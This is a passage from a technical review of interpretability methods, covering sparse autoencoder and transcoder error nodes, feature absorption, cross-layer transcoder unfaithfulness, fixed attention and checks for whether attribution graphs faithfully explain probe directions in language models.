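A mismatch between a probe and a dictionary can also come from a flaw in the probe. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that responds to ungrammatical sentences but often did not match the labels of a standard grammar dataset. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from 25% of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, the feature did considerably better than an ordinary probe trained on the original labels. The probe had presumably learned some of the labelling mistakes, so a dictionary could leave out that part of the probe's direction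 without losing information about grammar.

Smith and colleagues had a similar problem in an early version of their data. All the questions were in the harmless set, so one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. They corrected the data before training their final probes. Otherwise, a probe could have relied heavily on punctuation, and a graph of its score could have shown this accurately.

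### Features that are silent when they should be active

A dictionary feature can be a good match for a concept and still fail to activate on some clear examples of it. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this using the first letter of a word, a concept for which the correct answer is always known. They trained a probe for each letter on Gemma 2 2B and looked for the SAE feature that best matched each probe.

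In one SAE at layer 3, feature 6510 activates on words that start with S, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81. But it does not activate on "short". Feature 1085 activates on "short" in its various spellings and also carries the information about the first letter.

Feature 1085 has a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of feature 6510's, so it would be easy to miss in a list of features ranked by similarity to the probe. On "short", however, it is about five times as active as feature 6510 is on other words, so it adds about as much to the probe score as feature 6510 does on those words. Setting feature 1085 to zero had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. This effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the part of the feature's decoder vector that lies along the probe direction.

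This is called feature absorption, because the specific feature takes over the general one's role. It results from the pressure towards few active features. Suppose a general concept is present in 25% of inputs and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. A dictionary that represents each concept separately has an average of 0.30 active features per input. If the specific feature writes both directions and the general feature is inactive whenever the specific one is active, the average falls to 0.25 and the reconstruction is still perfect.

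Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on artificial data with these frequencies, and it learned the absorbed version. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines absorption more broadly, as a general feature failing to activate on part of a narrower concept. It gives the same reason, that keeping both features active can reduce sparsity.

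Absorption adds nothing to the error nodes. If the "starts with S" probe is the target, the edge from feature 1085 supplies the probe's score on "short", and the error-node share could be zero. The graph is hard to read, though, because a feature labelled "short" doesn't look like evidence about a first letter, and the only clue that it is one is the size of its edge into the probe.

The problem is worse if researchers decompose the direction first, because they would list feature 6510, look for it in the graph for "short", and find no node. In the earlier two-dimensional example, similarly, one feature matched the direction exactly, but a different feature was active and supplied the whole score. Absorption could also contribute to the weak fit that Palit and colleagues found for sentiment, if many specific features each carry a little of the sentiment and appear in few graphs.

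Feature splitting is less harmful. In a layer-0 SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with an uppercase "L". Together they cover the concept "starts with L", and their labels make this obvious.

### What the error vector contains

If reconstruction errors pointed in random directions, they would have little effect on most probe scores. An error vector of length $\|e\|$ in $d$ dimensions would raise or lower the score of a unit-length probe by about $\|e\|/\sqrt{d}$. For an error of length 46 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, that is about 1 point, and these changes would average out over many prompts.

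Early evidence suggested that SAE errors do more damage than random errors of the same size. In GPT-2 small, replacing residual-stream activations with their SAE reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as replacing them with random vectors at the same distance from the originals. The reconstructions' shorter length didn't explain the gap, since correcting it didn't help. The errors seemed to be systematic and to damage something the model depends on.

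But the comparison with a random vector was probably unfair. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites two follow-up studies in which the effect disappeared when the baseline was instead a step along the difference between two real activations. Activations hardly vary along most random directions, and the model may be insensitive to them. SAE errors seem to do about as much damage as ordinary variation of the same size.

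This changes the level of noise to expect in a probe score. A concept direction is usually one along which activations do vary. If errors are distributed like activations, with covariance $\Sigma_x$, their typical contribution is

$$\|e\|\,\sqrt{\frac{w^\top \Sigma_x\, w}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_x}}$$

where the trace in the denominator is the total variance over all dimensions. If activations vary ten times as much along $w$ as along an average direction, the error of length 46 contributes about 3 points instead of 1. An error node that contributes 3 points to a score of 5 would then look important on one prompt and still be noise.

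#### The part that a linear map can predict

Engels and colleagues asked how much of the error is systematic. They collected about 247,000 activations from each of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and fitted a linear map that predicts the SAE's error vector from the activation. Depending on the SAE, the map explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, and typically about half. Predicting only the size of the error worked better, explaining 70% to 95% of its variance.

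Let $B$ be the fitted map and $\varepsilon$ the part of the error that it can't predict. Leaving out a constant, the error's contribution to a probe score splits in two:

$$w^\top e = (B^\top w)^\top x + w^\top \varepsilon$$

The first term is the dot product of the activation with $B^\top w$, so it is also the score of a direction. Researchers could make that direction the target of a second graph and continue the trace. Only the second term can't be traced further. For a transcoder's error node, $x$ would be the MLP's input, and researchers would first need to check that a linear map predicts transcoder errors as well as it predicts SAE errors.

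The figure of one half is also an average over all dimensions of the activation. The error along a particular concept direction may be much more or much less predictable than that. A single regression with $w^\top e$ as the target would measure this.

An error can be perfectly predictable without containing missing features. If an SAE reconstructed every activation $x$ as $0.9x$, the error would be $0.1x$. Error nodes would then supply 10% of every probe score without containing any concept that the dictionary lacks. The Gemma reconstructions are about 10% too short, but the predicted errors have a cosine of only about 0.5 with the activations. About a quarter of their squared length therefore lies along the activation, and shortening doesn't explain the rest.

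Engels and colleagues think the predictable part of the error contains features that the SAE hasn't learned yet, while the rest contains fewer of them. To test this, they trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE for the predictable part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the other, and its features were about 5 percentage points easier to interpret. These differences support the idea but are small. Adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so leaving out the unpredictable part also makes the predictions worse.

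#### Comparing errors across prompts

Comparing classes helps show which of these errors matter for a probe. In the earlier toxicity example, a toxic sentence scored 100 and harmless reference sentences averaged 85. Suppose error nodes contribute 30 points to both the toxic sentence's score and the reference average. Errors then account for 30% of the toxic sentence's score but none of the 15-point gap. Researchers could ignore this constant distortion when explaining why the sentence counts as toxic.

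If the contributions are instead 40 and 28, the error-node share rises only to 40%, but errors account for 12 of the 15 points, or 80% of the gap. If this happens across many toxic sentences, the dictionary is missing much of what separates the classes. If the difference changes sign from sentence to sentence, it is more likely to be noise.

#### Errors that feed later features

Errors can also matter without reaching the probe directly. The best evidence comes from a 2025 study that replicated Marks and colleagues' grammar circuits in Gemma 2 2B. The model had to choose a verb that agreed with a distant subject, as in "The girls that the assistants hate". The researchers kept only the prompts on which the model was confident. In all but the last two layers, they replaced the residual-stream error nodes at the last token with their averages over the dataset.

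Performance fell to 13%, on a scale where 100% is the full model and 0% is the model with every node replaced by its average. Restoring only the 25 most important features at layer 18 or 19 raised it to between 75% and 85%. Much of the errors' effect therefore seems to pass through ordinary features in those layers, including one for plural subjects.

The researchers favour the explanation that the errors contain intermediate steps in computing these features. A model may build up a feature over several layers, and an SAE trained on one layer may not detect it until it is nearly complete. The errors could also contain complete features that the dictionary missed. Alternatively, replacing so many errors at once may produce activations unlike any that normally occur in the model, causing later layers to fail.

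For a probe that reads after layer 19, errors like these would leave the direct error-node share low, because the large edges into the probe would come from features at layers 18 and 19. Much of the input to those features would come from errors, which the replacement and completeness scores would show.

### Tests with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so it is hard to tell a missing feature from a badly learned one. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids this problem by generating artificial activations, each the sum of a few of 16,384 known feature directions in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and some occur only when a more general one does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The standard test trains SAEs with only 4,096 features on these data, because a real dictionary is also likely to have fewer features than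 the model.

No SAE recovered the features perfectly. In the best design, SAE features had an average F1 score of about 0.88 as detectors of the true features they matched best. Ordinary probes trained on the 4,096 most frequent true features reached 0.974. The gap that Kantamneni and colleagues found in language models therefore appears even when every concept is a single direction, so the limits of SAE training alone can produce it.

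A second benchmark study shows that detecting features accurately with an SAE doesn't guarantee that its decoder directions are accurate. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) trained 35 SAEs on the same synthetic data. For true features common enough to fit in the dictionary, a probe on 16 SAE features was more than 99% accurate with almost every SAE. But the average cosine between the SAEs' decoder vectors and their matched true directions ranged from only 0.56 to 0.79.

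Squaring those values roughly estimates how much of a true direction its best match covers, about 31% in the worst SAE and 62% in the best. The average coverage would be somewhat higher, because the average of squares exceeds the square of the average. So a concept can be easy to detect from a dictionary's features even when no single decoder vector matches it well.

The study also casts doubt on a popular benchmark based on SHIFT, the method for removing a classifier's unintended cues. The benchmark scores an SAE by how well deleting a few of its features removes a bias from a probe. A perfect dictionary, built from the true features, scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When 500 features were deleted, better dictionaries tended to score worse, with a rank correlation of −0.64. Removing a bias is useful in itself, but it isn't good evidence that the deleted features are the model's true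 features.

In synthetic tests, the number of true features an SAE recovers depends heavily on the data and on what counts as recovery. Korznikov and colleagues report that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in their test.

Synthetic data would also allow an exact test of error nodes. A researcher could use one true feature as the probe direction and compute the error's contribution to the probe's score. Because every component of the activation is known, the researcher could split this contribution exactly into the part from features that the dictionary lacks and the part from features that it learned imperfectly. The main limitation is that the synthetic concepts are all straight directions by design. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that real models may represent some concepts in other ways, and that nobody knows how many features or how much correlation would be realistic.

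### What makes the error smaller

A larger dictionary mainly reduces the predictable part of the error. Engels and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes with about the same number of active features. At the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the predictable part shrank as the dictionaries grew, but the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant. At some other layers, the unpredictable part also fell somewhat. If the trend at the middle layers continues, even a very large dictionary would leave both kinds of error. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, so a prompt with large error nodes would probably still have them with a larger dictionary.

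Kantamneni and colleagues found that increasing the dictionary from 16,000 features to a million made relatively little difference to the accuracy of SAE probes. Changing the dictionary's size didn't solve absorption, which Chanin and colleagues found in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. A larger dictionary might still help with a rare concept such as refusal, but Kissane and colleagues left testing this to future work.

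Allowing more features to be active at once reduces the unpredictable part of the error, and it made SAE probes more accurate. However, it also makes the explanation longer and the features less precise. In the synthetic tests, SAEs with more active features found more of the true cases but gave more false alarms.

Better encoders help less than you would expect from their reconstruction scores. Engels and colleagues replaced the SAE encoder with gradient pursuit, the step-by-step method described earlier, and kept the number of active features the same. The total unexplained variance fell by 3–5%, but the unpredictable part of it hardly changed.

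In the synthetic tests, SAEs that choose their features by matching pursuit reconstructed their inputs better than any other design but recovered the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, these SAEs explained even more of the variance and recovered the features less well. They seem to use accidental overlaps between directions to improve reconstruction. In an attribution graph, a dictionary like this could have small error nodes because part of the score that belonged to error had been assigned to the wrong features.

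Other designs accept worse reconstruction in exchange for better features. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested parts of its dictionary to each reconstruct the activation on their own, so the smallest part has to learn general concepts. In the synthetic tests, this design had relatively poor reconstructions but recovered the features best. Smith and colleagues also consider it a substantial step against absorption. The nested SAE of Der and colleagues made a similar trade-off in attribution graphs. However, Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs and found no statistically significant improvement in probing from older to newer ones. Their follow-up, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, concludes that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to usefulness.

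When a dictionary lacks a concept, training on targeted data has worked best so far. Kissane and colleagues obtained a usable refusal feature by training on chat text, without enlarging the dictionary or changing its design. Even an SAE trained on 100 million tokens of instructions, a quarter of the usual amount, preserved the refusal direction better than the SAE trained on web text. The choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat text reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on web text.

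The benefit was smaller for harmful intent. Smith and colleagues continued training existing SAEs on chat data, which closed about half of the gap between probes on a few features and ordinary probes. But the loss from using the whole reconstruction on unfamiliar prompts fell only from 0.048 to 0.039. The extra training may have done more to gather a scattered concept into fewer features than to recover missing information. A graph would then have fewer and clearer feature nodes, but its error nodes would be nearly the same size.

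The features in a dictionary also depend partly on its random initialisation. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compares SAEs that differ only in this respect. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. Researchers should therefore trace the same probe score with dictionaries from several runs before concluding that dictionaries generally miss a concept. An error contribution that appears with all of them is better evidence for that conclusion than one that appears with a single dictionary.

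Some of a dictionary's error can also be traced to earlier parts of the model without retraining the dictionary. Engels and colleagues used the outputs of SAEs on earlier parts of Gemma 2 9B to predict the errors of an SAE at layer 20. Each earlier part explained between 6% and 10% of the total error. Such links could give error nodes some inputs, though most of the error would remain unexplained.

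## Whether the graph explains the direction or its approximation

A dictionary graph with small error nodes may still not show how the model computes a probe score. Researchers replace the model's MLPs with a dictionary, and they may also replace the direction $w$ with an approximation $\hat{w}$ made from a few features. Using $w$ itself as the target avoids the approximation, but the graph still depends on the dictionary that replaces the MLPs.

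The effect of the first is easy to measure, because the edge from any source $s$ splits exactly into a part for the approximation and a part for the residual $r$:

$$A_{s \to w} = A_{s \to \hat{w}} + A_{s \to r}$$

No such formula exists for the second substitution. It raises the question of whether the replacement model is mechanistically faithful, meaning that it reaches its result in the same way as the original.

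### Why matching activations prove little

The corrected replacement model matches the original on the prompt because the error terms are defined to make it match:

$$\hat{y} + (y - \hat{y}) = y$$

This holds for any $\hat{y}$, so a dictionary of random features would match the original model's activations and probe scores on the prompt as exactly as a well-trained one. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it further away.

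A dictionary with no reconstruction error on its training data can still be wrong about the mechanism. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the text contains an insult and 0 otherwise, and let $x_2$ be 1 if it contains an exclamation mark and 0 otherwise. Suppose an MLP computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and writes the result along a toxicity direction. If insults and exclamation marks always occur together in the training data, a feature that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ reconstructs the MLP's output perfectly. The graph then traces the toxicity score to the exclamation mark and predicts that deleting the mark will lower the score from 1 to 0, but the real score stays at 1.

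Leaving out the error terms gives a harder test. Ameisen and colleagues measured the 50% next-token agreement mentioned earlier on prompts where the 18-layer model was right but less than 80% confident, which excludes the easiest cases. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59% for a CLT on GPT-2 Small. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but on prompts from the tasks it studies. The choice of prompts could account for much of the difference.

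None of these figures concerns a probe. To test one, researchers could run the replacement model without error terms up to the probe's layer and compare the probe's scores there with its scores on the original model. But matching scores wouldn't show that the two models compute them the same way. In the insult example, the scores would match on every text similar to the training data.

### Perturbation tests

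A better test is to change something in the original model and see whether the graph predicted the effect. Making the change only in the replacement model would be pointless because that model matches the graph by definition, as noted in *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in the image generator FLUX.1.

Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much downstream features changed. The changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph. This is good evidence that the graphs identify connections that matter. But both quantities ignore sign, so the test can't show whether a feature raises or lowers another.

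They also made the same change in both models and compared the effects on the activations. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancy grew considerably over the following layers, and larger dictionaries didn't reduce it. The replacement model reproduced the direction of the effects better than their size, possibly because it keeps the normalisation denominators fixed.

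As with reconstruction errors, the overall size of the discrepancy is weak evidence of its effect on one probe's score. Comparing the predicted and actual changes in $w^\top x$ would measure that effect directly.

The growth of the discrepancy suggests that nodes a layer or two before the probe are probably more reliable than long paths through the probe graph back to the input words.

Some successful predictions are also uninformative because they are nearly guaranteed. With attention held fixed, removing a feature almost has to change the targets of its direct edges as predicted. Predictions about indirect effects are more informative. For example, if feature A raises feature B and feature B raises the toxicity score, removing A should lower the score by lowering B.

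In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values to change the model's output. They also typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. These experiments support the broad outline of a graph but not its edge weights.

### Two toy models with known mechanisms

Nobody has a complete account of a language model's mechanisms, so the clearest failures come from small networks whose mechanism researchers chose themselves.

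#### A feature for one repeated example

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders to imitate a layer that takes the absolute value of each input:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

On random inputs, the transcoder learned these two features for each dimension, which is the correct mechanism. Olah then made 5% of the training data copies of a single point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, \dots)$. The transcoder learned an extra feature for that point:

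$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p^\top x - b)$$

The original layer does not treat $p$ specially. The extra feature lets the transcoder reconstruct $p$ with one active feature instead of three, which lowers the sparsity penalty. Olah found that such features appear when the repetition and the penalty are together large enough.

With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the extra feature has a value of $3 - 2 = 1$ at $p$ and correctly writes 1 to each of the first three outputs. If a probe reads only the second output, the graph attributes the probe's score equally to the first three inputs, although only the second input matters in the real layer. Lowering the first input to 0.9 leaves the real score at 1, but the extra feature predicts 0.9.

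Similarly, if a content warning appears many times in a dictionary's training text, the dictionary might learn one feature for the whole warning, and the graph would not show which of the warning's words the model uses.

Olah proposes adding a penalty for the difference between the transcoder's Jacobian (its matrix of derivatives) and the layer's. One can estimate this difference cheaply with random vectors $v$:

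$$\|J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{T}}\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v\,\|J_{\mathrm{MLP}}\,v - J_{\mathrm{T}}\,v\|_2^2$$

Here $J_{\mathrm{T}}$ is the transcoder's Jacobian, and the entries of $v$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The penalty removed the feature for $p$, though some of the remaining features were slightly inaccurate. The penalty may be harder to use in a language model. A transcoder can match derivatives with features that have large weights but are barely active. A perfect match may also be undesirable, since a neuron that serves several concepts adds derivatives that are irrelevant to the current one. Olah presents all of this as preliminary.

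#### A missing step

Single-layer transcoders have to stay fairly close to the model's computation because they must reproduce its real activations after every MLP. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is less constrained, since an early feature can write directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows how this can leave a step out of the explanation.

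The test network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) from four inputs that are each 1 or −1. XOR is true when its two inputs differ. Four neurons in the first layer detect the differences, and one neuron in the second layer combines them:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table that wrote the final answer straight from the inputs. Single-layer transcoders learned the real second step.

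The CLT's sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because it depends on the length of a feature's decoder vectors concatenated into one vector. Four decoder vectors of length 1 have a concatenated length of 2, while four separate features with one such vector each would have lengths that sum to 4. Once an early feature is active, having it write to later layers as well therefore adds less to the penalty than activating separate features there.

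If a probe reads the final answer $i$, the graph scores perfectly on every earlier measure of quality, with an error-node share of zero and completeness and replacement scores of 1. But it still omits the AND step, even though disconnecting the second layer from the first would break the real network.

One reply to this example was that a faithful explanation matters because it predicts behaviour on new inputs, so the researchers should show inputs on which the CLT gives the wrong answer. The researchers agreed that this would be a useful test but consider faithfulness a stronger requirement, since two methods of multiplication can give the same answer for all numbers and still work differently. Predictions probably matter most to someone auditing a probe, but they should include the effects of changing the model's internal activations, which the CLT already fails to predict.

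The researchers suggest penalising each layer's decoder vector separately. Someone who tried a version of this on Qwen 3 saw little difference in how active features were spread across the layers.

### Signs of the same problems in language models

CLTs for language models also seem to use early layers more than later ones. In the researchers' CLT for GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Single-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers of active features in every layer. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of a public CLT's contribution to the top token came from the first two layers, while the contribution from single-layer transcoders was spread fairly evenly across layers.

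This is another possible reason why two layer-0 features dominated the toxicity predictions of Palit and colleagues, who also used a CLT for Gemma 2 2B. A CLT that is biased towards early layers might produce this pattern even if the model computed toxicity over many layers. Repeating the analysis with single-layer transcoders would help to show whether the pattern comes from the CLT or the model.

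The choice of dictionary can change the explanation. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT software licence, including the word "sell" near the end of a list of verbs. The graph from a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) looked like a lookup table from the licence's words to "sell", while the graph from single-layer transcoders included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these general features made the model predict "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The features therefore affect the model, though this doesn't prove that the rest of the single-layer graph is right.

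Ameisen and colleagues found a milder case. On a prompt about which country Copenhagen is in, single-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The CLT graph merged the repeated Copenhagen features, which hid this interaction.

Goodfire tested a CLT on a mechanism that other researchers had already partly worked out. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small predicts a later year, using neurons that promote larger numbers than the input and suppress smaller ones. The CLT found features that promote larger numbers, but some promoted much the same years regardless of the input, and one contributed only when the input year ended in 11. Other features, such as one that promotes even numbers after odd ones, had no clear counterpart in the known mechanism. Goodfire chose the features from a single prompt, so using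 more prompts might give a cleaner match.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) offer a way to tell which transcoder features to trust. They compared 13 public transcoders with the neurons they replace and found that some features have almost the same input and output vectors as a single neuron. In late layers, these "neuron features" often make up about half of all feature activations. They mostly reappear when training starts from a different random initialization, and they account for most of the agreement between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's. The other features often have clear meanings but match the MLP's computation poorly.

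They conclude that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the MLP, which may be slightly too strong. In their largest transcoder, 22,000 of about a million features reappeared in a second training run, but only 10,500 of those were neuron features.

In the same paper, keeping only the most active neurons of Gemma 3 4B and adding a trained linear correction reproduced the model's next-token probabilities better than transcoders did, even though it reconstructed the MLP outputs worse. A dictionary with smaller error nodes therefore doesn't necessarily produce a more accurate graph.

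### What fixed attention hides

An attribution graph shows what attention heads copy between tokens but not why they attend where they do. This matters when a concept depends on how words combine. Suppose a head would add 5 points to a toxicity score if it attended only to the word "idiot". If an earlier "you" raises its attention to "idiot" from 0.1 to 0.9, the head's contribution rises from 0.5 to 4.5. The graph attributes all 4.5 of these points to "idiot" and none to "you". Removing "you" would therefore lower the head's contribution by 4 points, but the graph predicts no change.

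The perturbation tests of Ameisen and colleagues can't detect this problem, since they held attention fixed in the original model too.

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied an example that bears directly on truth probes. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow, and then whether it is red. A feature for plausible properties was active for yellow, and a feature for statements that don't fit together was active for red. Both received strong input from features on the word "banana", but these inputs didn't explain why a different feature was active in each case.

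The attention heads explained the model's answer. One group attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another attends to it when the colour doesn't fit. Changing the colour information these heads used from yellow to red changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". A graph of a truth score that holds attention fixed could show a large edge from "banana" but omit the comparison that determines whether the statement is true.

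Their method uses the fact that an attention score, before the softmax that turns scores into attention weights, is a product of two activations. Let $x_q$ be the activation at the attending position and $x_k$ the one at the position it may attend to. Writing both as sums of SAE features gives

$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i^{q}\, a_j^{k}\,\big(d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j\big) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

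where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights, and $a_i^q$ and $a_j^k$ are the feature activations at the two positions. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, such as "yellow" and "banana".

Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to an edge. For a probe that reads right after an attention layer, the same calculation would give

$$L_h = a_s\,\alpha_h\; w^\top O_h V_h\, d_s$$

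where $\alpha_h$ is the head's attention from the probe's position to the source feature, and $O_h V_h$ is the matrix through which it copies. A researcher could find the heads with the largest $L_h$ and then break down their attention scores.

This fixes only part of the problem. An attention weight depends on how one position's score compares with the others, so explaining one score doesn't fully explain where a head attends. The number of possible chains of heads also grows exponentially with the number of layers between two nodes. To avoid such chains, the researchers placed SAE features at every layer, but attributions through the MLPs are then no longer linear, so the graph loses the exact sum that made the probe graph attractive. On a multiple-choice question, error nodes also hid how the model determined which answer was correct.

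Fixed attention probably does less harm for some concepts than for others. It made little difference to refusal steering in the tests by Cheng and colleagues, but it may do much more harm for truth, because judging a statement often means comparing one word with another.

### Different circuits for one task

A faithful graph might not be the only correct one. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for several circuits in GPT-2 that perform the same task, which is to complete a sentence like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The nodes were attention heads and MLPs, and the researchers set every connection outside the circuit to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

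Two of the circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and performed the task perfectly, but shared only 96, or 4.1% of their union. Across 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit. Chen and colleagues conclude that each circuit is meaningful but that none is "the" mechanism for the task.

Part of this variety may come from the search. An optimiser that can choose from about 32,500 connections might assemble a working circuit that the intact model doesn't rely on. But removal tests in the same study suggest that the full model does depend on certain connections. Three connections formed a circuit with 86.7% accuracy. Removing any one of them from the full model barely changed accuracy, but removing any two cut it from 100% to about 31%.

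Circuits that look different can also do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found 75 circuits for copying a sequence in five Pythia models, using words of different frequencies. The circuits for rare and common words differed, but connections found with one group of words also helped with the others. Except in the smallest model, a core shared by most word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. So two probe graphs with different nodes don't prove that the model has two mechanisms.

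*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on one version of a task often fail on another. A toxicity probe's score may likewise come from different mechanisms for slurs and for veiled threats, and an average of their graphs would then describe neither mechanism.

These results don't carry over directly to attribution graphs. Computing an attribution graph involves no search, so the model, prompt, dictionary and direction together determine every edge before pruning. But the researcher still chooses the dictionary, and a different choice can change the graph completely while the probe score stays the same, as in the licence example.

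### Which directions affect behaviour

A probe graph traces what produces a score but doesn't show whether the model uses the signal, and a feature's apparent meaning can be misleading about this. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), two CLT features that seemed to represent green were active on a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

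The effective feature fed downstream features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other fed features for numerical colour codes, and suppressing it did change the answer when the question asked for green's code.

The researchers ranked these connections with a measure called target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

$$V_{ij}^{\mathrm{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

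Here $V_{ij}$ is the fixed weight from feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ through the residual stream. The fraction is the average activation of $i$, weighted by the activation of $j$. It reduces the importance of connections between features that are rarely active together.

They then tested this on 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely they were to change the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing would give 0.5, it scored 0.457 from example texts alone and 0.381 when it also saw the downstream connections. Adding the words that each feature promotes improved the score to 0.355. The connections helped, but even the best score was closer to random guessing than to perfect.

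Anthropic expects the approach to work for any vector in the residual stream, which would include concept directions, but tested it only on dictionary features. To adapt the approach to a concept direction, one could replace $V_{ij}$ with the dot product of the direction and the later feature's encoder vector, and $a_i$ with the probe score minus its average.

### Checks for a traced direction

The two substitutions need different checks. For the first, researchers can trace four targets on the same prompt: the direction, its approximation, the residual and a set of random directions. Each takes one extra backward pass for its direct edges. These invented numbers show what the comparison could reveal:

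| Source | Direction | Approximation | Residual | Typical size for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult feature | 8 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Exclamation-mark feature | 2 | 4 | −2 | 3 |
| Error nodes | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 4 | |

The approximation accounts for two-thirds of the score, but its graph wrongly has the exclamation-mark feature at the top. That feature's edge to the real direction is smaller than its typical edge to a random direction, so it probably has no special connection with toxicity.

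Random directions are a necessary control because some parts of a model affect almost everything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits of attention heads and MLPs overlap even for unrelated tasks, such as addition and science questions, and aren't specific to either task, although circuits of neurons are task-specific. As explained earlier, activations should vary as much along the random directions as they do along the concept direction.

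Checking the second substitution requires either changing the dictionary or intervening in the original model. Similar graphs from two dictionaries are better evidence than a graph from one, but dictionaries trained on the same text can share a mistake. For example, both might learn a feature for the same repeated content warning. A graph of the model's own neurons is a more independent comparison.

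Removing the graph's features and measuring the original probe score tests the graph more directly. Palit and colleagues have done this for whole groups of features. The next step would be to compare the predicted and actual change for each feature without freezing attention. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a general framework for such tests. It samples interventions at random, makes matching changes in the explanation and the original network, and measures how much the results differ. For a probe, the result to compare would be the change in $w^\top x$.

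A check that needs less compute would adapt Olah's Jacobian penalty to a single direction. Let $g$ be the gradient of the probe score with respect to an MLP's output, and let $J_{\mathrm{MLP}}$ and $J_{\mathrm{T}}$ be the Jacobians of the MLP and its transcoder. Comparing $J_{\mathrm{MLP}}^\top g$ with $J_{\mathrm{T}}^\top g$ would show whether the MLP and the transcoder depend on the same inputs for this score. In the insult example, the first vector would show dependence on the insult and the second on the exclamation mark.

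| Check | Status |
|---|---|
| Trace the direction, approximation, residual and random directions | Proposal |
| Repeat the graph with a second dictionary | Done for next tokens, proposal for probe scores |
| Remove groups of features and measure the original score | Done by Palit and colleagues |
| Compare predicted and actual effects one feature at a time | Done between features by Ameisen and colleagues, proposal for probe scores |
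| Compare Jacobians | Done for MLPs as a whole by Shabalin and Piotrowski, proposal for single directions |
| Trace why heads attend | Done for next tokens by Kamath and colleagues, proposal for probe scores |

### When an approximate graph is good enough

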